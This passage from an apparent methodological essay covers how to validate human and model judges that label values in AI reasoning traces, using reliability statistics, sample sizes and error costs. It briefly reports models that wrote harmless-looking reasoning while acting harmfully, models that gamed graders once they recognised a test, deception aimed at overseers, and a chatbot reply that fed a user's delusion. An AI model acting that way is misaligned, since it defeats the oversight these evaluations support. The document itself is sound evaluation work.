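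Training can also change the wording of a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models trained with monitoring of their reasoning wrote harmless-looking traces while behaving harmfully. To build their test models, Højmark and colleagues instructed a model to please a particular party, rewrote its reasoning so that this looked like its own goal, and trained it on the result. The trained models mostly favoured that party, so their language and behaviour changed together. Training that rewarded only the language might change the traces without changing the behaviour.

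Another problem arises when models recognise that they are being tested. In one transcript published by Højmark and colleagues, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice. A coder who saw only the choice would credit the model with respect for users. To reduce this risk, the researchers taught the models about the grader through training documents instead of stating its preferences in the prompt. The war experiment had a baseline and a second condition, and according to the paper's title, models judge differently when tested for alignment. Researchers can separately analyse traces that mention a test, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

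### When the expression itself matters

Some uses of value labels don't depend on the model's real motives, because people act on what models write. If a model advises a manager to reject a job applicant because of the applicant's age, the advice does the same harm whether or not age was the model's real reason. Anthropic's counts of the values in Claude's answers are useful because they describe what users were told.

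This argument is weaker for reasoning traces, which fewer people read. Where users see only a summary, a study of the effect on readers should code the summary. But a trace can still affect what the model does next, as it did when *MoReBench* replaced models' reasoning with an expert's.

Readers also tend to rely on stated reasons because they assume the reasons are real. Suppose a model recommends a clinic and writes that it prioritized safety, when it actually picked the first clinic on the list. A patient who trusts that explanation may not check the clinic's safety record. A coder who labeled the text "safety" would be correct, even though the explanation misled the patient.

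## What reliability an alignment evaluation should require

Once researchers know how well their coders agree, they have to decide whether that agreement is good enough. Many use a conventional scale. Some follow Krippendorff and require 0.800, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions, while others look up a word such as "moderate" or "substantial" in a table from 1977. Both conventions are older than language models, and the people who proposed them claimed less for them than many users assume.

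### Where the cut-offs come from

Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 rule to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. Krippendorff wrote that correlations between hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.8, so the rule began as an observation about one use of coded data. Krippendorff also advises stricter cut-offs when the results affect people's lives, according to ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a software guide that draws on the textbook's 2019 edition.

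Correlations weaken gradually as label reliability falls, with no abrupt change at 0.8. By the attenuation formula, a true correlation of 0.50 with a perfectly measured variable would appear as about 0.45 if the labels had a reliability of 0.80, and as about 0.41 at 0.667. A somewhat larger sample would make up for the lost statistical power.

Krippendorff's remark also applies only if the coders' disagreements are random. Reidsma and Carletta tested what happens when they aren't. They generated 3,000 artificial items with known labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes, trained a program on 2,000 items and tested it on the rest. When the mistakes were random, the program didn't learn them and was more accurate than its test score suggested. When the simulated coder overused one label, the program learned to overuse it too, and its score rose because the test labels contained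 the same mistake. If the real pattern in the data was weak, the score could be misleadingly high even with a kappa above 0.8.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether one coder's label predicts the other's. If one coder often chooses fairness where the other chooses care, the disagreement has a pattern. The test doesn't work for yes-or-no labels, because when one coder says yes to a disputed item, the other must have said no. For such labels, researchers can instead count the disagreements in each direction, as in Young's comparison of hint classifiers, where 883 of the 885 disagreements over sycophancy traces were in the same direction.

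The verbal labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four classes from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43 per cent of the 149 patients from Winnipeg. That gives a kappa of 0.208, which is so close to the border between "slight" and "fair" that the label depends on rounding. The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.10 to 0.32.

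Researchers have used the table far beyond that example. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a review of medical research, found that most studies interpret kappa with it. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025) counts more than 92,000 citations and objects that the bands rest on personal experience and ignore the numbers of subjects, raters and categories. (It also describes them as designed for tables with two categories, although the neurologists had four.)

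*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (2025) adds that people apply the bands to measures other than kappa and ignore uncertainty. In its main example, five obstetricians classified recordings of babies' heartbeats as normal or abnormal. Their kappa was 0.45, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.67, so their agreement could be "fair", "moderate" or "substantial".

Stricter words don't solve the problem. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* describes an objection by McHugh, who thought it misleading to call 0.61 "substantial" in a clinical laboratory, where an error rate of 40 per cent would be serious. McHugh's alternative labels are harsher:

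| Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Fair | Minimal |
| 0.50 | Moderate | Weak |
| 0.70 | Substantial | Moderate |
| 0.85 | Almost perfect | Strong |

If two labels are equally common, a kappa of 0.61 means that the coders agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Two equally accurate coders who made independent mistakes would each be wrong about 11 per cent of the time, not the 40 per cent that the kappa might seem to imply. A laboratory might still find that error rate unacceptable, but it would have to know the consequences of the mistakes to decide.

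### Three ways to set a standard

The advantage of a fixed cut-off is that researchers can commit to it before they see their results. To apply it properly, they need to consider the uncertainty in their reliability estimate. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five people rated newspaper coverage of an election candidate in 40 articles. Alpha was 0.76. Resampling the ratings gave an estimated 1 per cent chance that the true alpha was below 0.70 and a 95 per cent chance that it was below 0.80, so the coding would almost certainly pass a cut-off of 0.70 and fail one of 0.80. The paper's program resamples pairs of ratings rather than whole articles, which probably understates the uncertainty somewhat, since several pairs can come from one article.

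The second approach is to require a model judge to agree with people as well as they agree with each other. This adapts to the difficulty of the task, but it becomes very lenient when people agree poorly. It also requires choosing how far below human agreement a judge may fall. Han and colleagues allowed up to one standard deviation below the human average, and 27 of the 54 judges passed. With a limit of half a standard deviation, 18 would have passed, and with the conventional statistical limit of 1.96, 33 would have passed. They calculated the standard deviation from only three pairs of experts, so the test's strictness depends heavily on how much those pairs happened to differ.

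Researchers can also base the required reliability on the decision the labels will inform. According to the University of York's statistics page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used. In an example from *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (2024), agreement of 0.70 may be fine for measuring runners' heart rates after a race, but if obstetricians agree only that well about babies' heartbeats, some patients will get too much treatment and others too little.

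Those two mistakes have different costs, and a single agreement figure hides the difference. Suppose an evaluator must decide whether to investigate a possible problem in a model. On average, investigating is the cheaper choice when:

probability of a problem > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to investigate at any probability above 1 per cent. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. Nobody can estimate precisely how much harm a dangerous model would do, and people with a stake in its release may underestimate it. But outsiders can at least dispute an explicit estimate of these harms, and a kappa of 0.80 doesn't include one.

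### Applying them to four uses

| Use of the labels | Fixed cut-off of 0.80 | Agreement as good as people's | Standard set by the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing common values | Rejects many usable judges | Reasonable if people agree well | Rates accurate to within a few points |
| Comparing models | Can pass a judge that creates a false difference | Same weakness | Known error rates for each model |
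| Detecting a rare, dangerous motive | Rejects useful screening tools | Nearly impossible to test | Few misses, and no more false alarms than people can review |
| Deciding on a release | Ignores the cost of errors | Ignores the cost of errors | A limit on undetected cases, plus evidence about conduct |

A mediocre judge can be good enough for describing common values. If 40 per cent of traces express a value, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 would label 44 per cent as expressing it, and its kappa against the correct labels would be only 0.59. An error of four percentage points does little harm if the purpose is to tell readers which values a model often expresses, and researchers can correct it with a few hundred randomly chosen human-coded traces.

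Comparisons between models are more demanding, because the judge's errors can differ from one model to another. Suppose two models each express honesty in half of their traces. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 on model A's traces, and a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 on model B's. It would label 90 per cent of each model's traces correctly, with a kappa of exactly 0.80 for both, and so meet the cut-off for each. But it would label 55 per cent of model A's traces as expressing honesty and 45 per cent of model B's, a ten-point difference due entirely to its errors. Anthropic's proposal to profile a model's values before and after release involves this kind of comparison, so it calls for human-coded samples from both versions.

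The fixed cut-off fails in the opposite direction when the motive is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 traces express an intention to deceive an overseer, and a judge finds 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. It flags 1,089 traces in total, most of them false alarms, and its kappa is 0.15, which is "slight" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. But people who read every flagged trace would find 90 of the 100 deceptive traces by reading about 1 per cent of the collection.

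Human agreement is also unhelpful as a benchmark here, because two people who were as accurate as this judge and made independent mistakes would agree with each other at a kappa of only about 0.07. The decision-based standard instead depends on how many dangerous traces the judge misses and whether the reviewers can handle the false alarms. Random misses may be tolerable if the aim is to learn whether the motive ever occurs, because the 90 detected cases already show that it does. Misses that share a cause are worse, because a judge that always overlooks deception phrased in polite business language could miss every case in a model that writes that way.

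Before releasing a model, a developer has to use the labels to estimate how often the motive could occur undetected. Suppose the developer will hold back a model if more than 1 in 1,000 traces express the motive, and a judge finds none in 3,000 independent traces. The true rate is probably below 0.1 per cent, just within the limit, if the judge never misses a case, but it could be 0.2 per cent if the judge catches only half. A judge known to catch at least 90 per cent of cases would have to find none in about 3,300 traces to show that the true rate is probably below 0.1 per cent.

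Even that claim covers only motives the model writes down, on prompts like those in the test. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, versions of o3 sometimes acted on a grader's supposed preferences without writing about graders, so a release decision also needs tests of the model's behavior.

### How many human-coded cases a claim needs

A judge's miss rate has to come from traces that do contain the value, which are often a small part of the validation sample. If the judge misses a share m of such traces, the probability that it catches all n in the sample is:

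(1 − m)ⁿ

The chance of finding no misses in n traces that contain the value falls to 5 per cent when the true miss rate, m, is about 3/n. If no misses appear among 80 such traces, the true miss rate could be nearly 4 per cent, and if none appear among 300, it could be 1 per cent. Higher miss rates are possible, but they would rarely produce no misses.

The next table shows how many traces researchers need, all containing the value, to support different claims at 95 per cent confidence. Missing the value in just one trace raises the required number by more than half.

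| Claim about the judge | Traces needed if it misses none | Traces needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| Misses at most 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Misses at most 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Misses at most 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Misses at most 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, using traces that do not express the value. When a value is rare, such traces are easy to find, but a random sample would need about 30,000 traces to include 300 that express a value present in 1 per cent of traces.

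Researchers need to find the 300 traces without relying on the judge's flags, because the miss rate among flagged traces is zero by definition. They could have people read traces from prompts that are likely to bring out the motive, or they could train a model to have it, as Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a particular party. A model trained to have the motive may express it more openly than one that acquired it by accident, so a judge that catches all of the trained model's traces could still miss subtler ones.

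The table also assumes that the traces are independent, so adding prompts improves the test more than adding traces from the same prompts.

The sample needed to measure agreement between human coders is calculated differently. The ATLAS.ti guide uses a formula that Krippendorff recommends. For four equally common codes, it requires 139 codings to test for an alpha of 0.800 and 81 for 0.667. The guide also gives a rule of thumb that each code should appear often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. If two coders each find a value in 10 per cent of traces, they would agree by chance that it is present in 1 trace in 100, so this rule requires 500 traces. At a prevalence of 1 per cent it would require 50,000, which rules out simple random sampling.

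Adding coders can reduce the number of texts needed without reducing the total number of judgements. According to *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, when 35 per cent of cases are positive, estimating percentage agreement of about 80 per cent to within five points would take 144 cases with three coders or 95 with eight. The three coders would make 432 judgements in total and the eight would make 760. A larger team may still be worthwhile for coding values, because three people are more likely than eight to share an unusual reading of a word such as "dignity".

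### One average across seven criteria

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, tested whether model judges could assess replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The study assessed the safety of visible answers rather than the values expressed in reasoning traces. It is still a good test of how much agreement on individual criteria can differ from the overall figure, because it reports agreement on each one.

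The researchers rewrote 16 case descriptions from the clinical literature as messages that a patient might send to a chatbot. Four models answered each message, producing 64 responses. With advice from psychologists and psychiatrists, the researchers wrote seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response validated a delusion or failed to suggest professional help. Two people answered all seven questions for every response, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.80. They then settled their disagreements together to produce the reference labels.

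Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa with those labels was 0.75 overall, Qwen's was 0.68 and Kimi's was 0.56. A majority vote of the three scored 0.74. But on single criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 for Kimi to 1.00 for Gemini. Part of that range reflects differences between the judges, but the majority vote's kappa varied almost as much, from 0.34 on whether the response encouraged or embellished the delusion to 0.97 on whether it failed to suggest professional help.

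Embellishing a delusion is among the more dangerous behaviors that the questions cover. In one example, a user believed that green shadows were trying to take away their magical powers. Llama advised the user to consider "creating a protective barrier", either physical or metaphysical depending on the nature of the powers. The vote's overall kappa of 0.74 doesn't show that the labels would catch such replies, because they matched people's judgments poorly on embellishment. Reliable labels for referrals can't make up for this, since a response can recommend a doctor and still feed the delusion.

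Reese and colleagues suggest that embellishment is harder to define as concrete behaviour. In earlier research they describe, which used questions tailored to each prompt, two people who checked GPT-4o's labels reached a kappa of 0.96. Tailored questions are easier to answer but have to be rewritten for every new prompt. Splitting embellishment into more specific questions, such as whether the reply gives advice that makes sense only if the delusion is true, might also make it somewhat easier to code.

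The low kappa doesn't show whether the vote flagged too many responses or missed embellishment. People could review the flagged responses and discard false alarms, but they wouldn't know where to look for missed cases. The estimate is also rough. If half the responses embellished the delusion, the interval around 0.34 would run from about 0.11 to 0.57. It would be wider if the 64 responses, which came from only 16 messages, carry less information than 64 independent ones. Gemini's perfect score is imprecise too, because the true rate of disagreement could be nearly 5 per cent even with no disagreements in 64 responses.

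All 16 messages came from cases of psychosis, so the study can't show how the judges would rate ordinary conversations. The human raters had no clinical training, and they had practised on three other cases while the researchers refined the questions. New raters who had only the written questions might agree less.

### How current checks compare

Published checks of model judges mostly rely on the first two standards, often together. Han and colleagues first required each judge's scores to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, a conventional threshold for a "very strong" correlation. Nine of the 36 judges that passed then failed the comparison with human agreement.

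Verbal bands for agreement, such as "substantial", are also still common, and they can confuse even the people who use them. Reese and colleagues describe their raters' kappa of 0.80 as "substantial" in one place and "almost perfect" in another. The difference would matter if a developer had promised to use only judges with "almost perfect" agreement.

Samples are usually large enough to estimate overall reliability but too small to estimate it for individual values. The main human coder in the MoralLens check labelled 64 responses. At the study's average rate, these would have about 110 labels, an average of about seven for each of the 16 rationales. A judge that found all seven examples of a rationale could still miss a third of that rationale's examples in the full dataset.

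The problem is greater for Anthropic's list of 339 values. The company's July 2026 follow-up included a test of 800 translated conversations. Even if people had coded all 800, a value found in 1 per cent of conversations would appear in only about eight, and a judge that caught all eight could still be missing 31 per cent of cases overall. Checking every value to a high standard would take an enormous amount of reading. A developer could instead choose the few values that would affect a decision, validate those thoroughly and describe the rest as exploratory.

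*MoReBench* had a much larger check. Its experts' kappa of 0.75 would fail a cut-off of 0.80, but that would be a poor reason to reject the benchmark, because its validation shows how the judge performed in its worst category. That is more useful to readers than an average a few hundredths higher.

The conditions of human coding deserve as much scrutiny as the agreement scores. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, says coders should work independently, using only written instructions, and warns that undocumented training, discussion between coders and settling doubts by consensus all inflate agreement. Using coders who know each other well or have a stake in the result can also inflate it. Krippendorff also cautions that two coders may be too few to represent everyone who will have to understand the results.

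According to *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, many statistical packages calculate kappa's standard error on the assumption that the true kappa is zero. This assumption is valid for testing whether coders agree more often than chance would predict, but it tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. A study therefore has to report how it calculated its confidence interval as well as the interval itself.

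### What a study should report

A study that measures the values in models' reasoning should give readers the following information.

- The text that coders saw: full reasoning traces, summaries or visible answers, with the models, the prompts and the number of traces from each prompt.
- The meaning of a label, including whether it records a mention, an endorsement or the reason for a decision.
- The complete codebook, and whether the researchers revised it after seeing the validation traces.
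- The number of human coders, their background and training, any stake they had in the results, and whether they worked independently and without seeing the judge's labels.
- The judge's exact version, prompt and settings, along with results from every other judge and prompt that the researchers tried.
- How the researchers chose the human-coded traces, including the probability of selection if they oversampled some kinds.
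- For each value and each model, the four counts of agreement and disagreement between the judge and the reference labels.
- Agreement between people and agreement between the judge and people, on the same measure and with intervals that allow for several traces per prompt.
- The observed rate of each value, the corrected rate and the method of correction.
- The largest miss rate and false-alarm rate that the data cannot rule out, for any value that affects a decision.
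- The standard that the labels had to meet, the costs that justify it and evidence that the researchers set it before they saw the results.
- Separate evidence about conduct, if the study draws conclusions about what a model will do.
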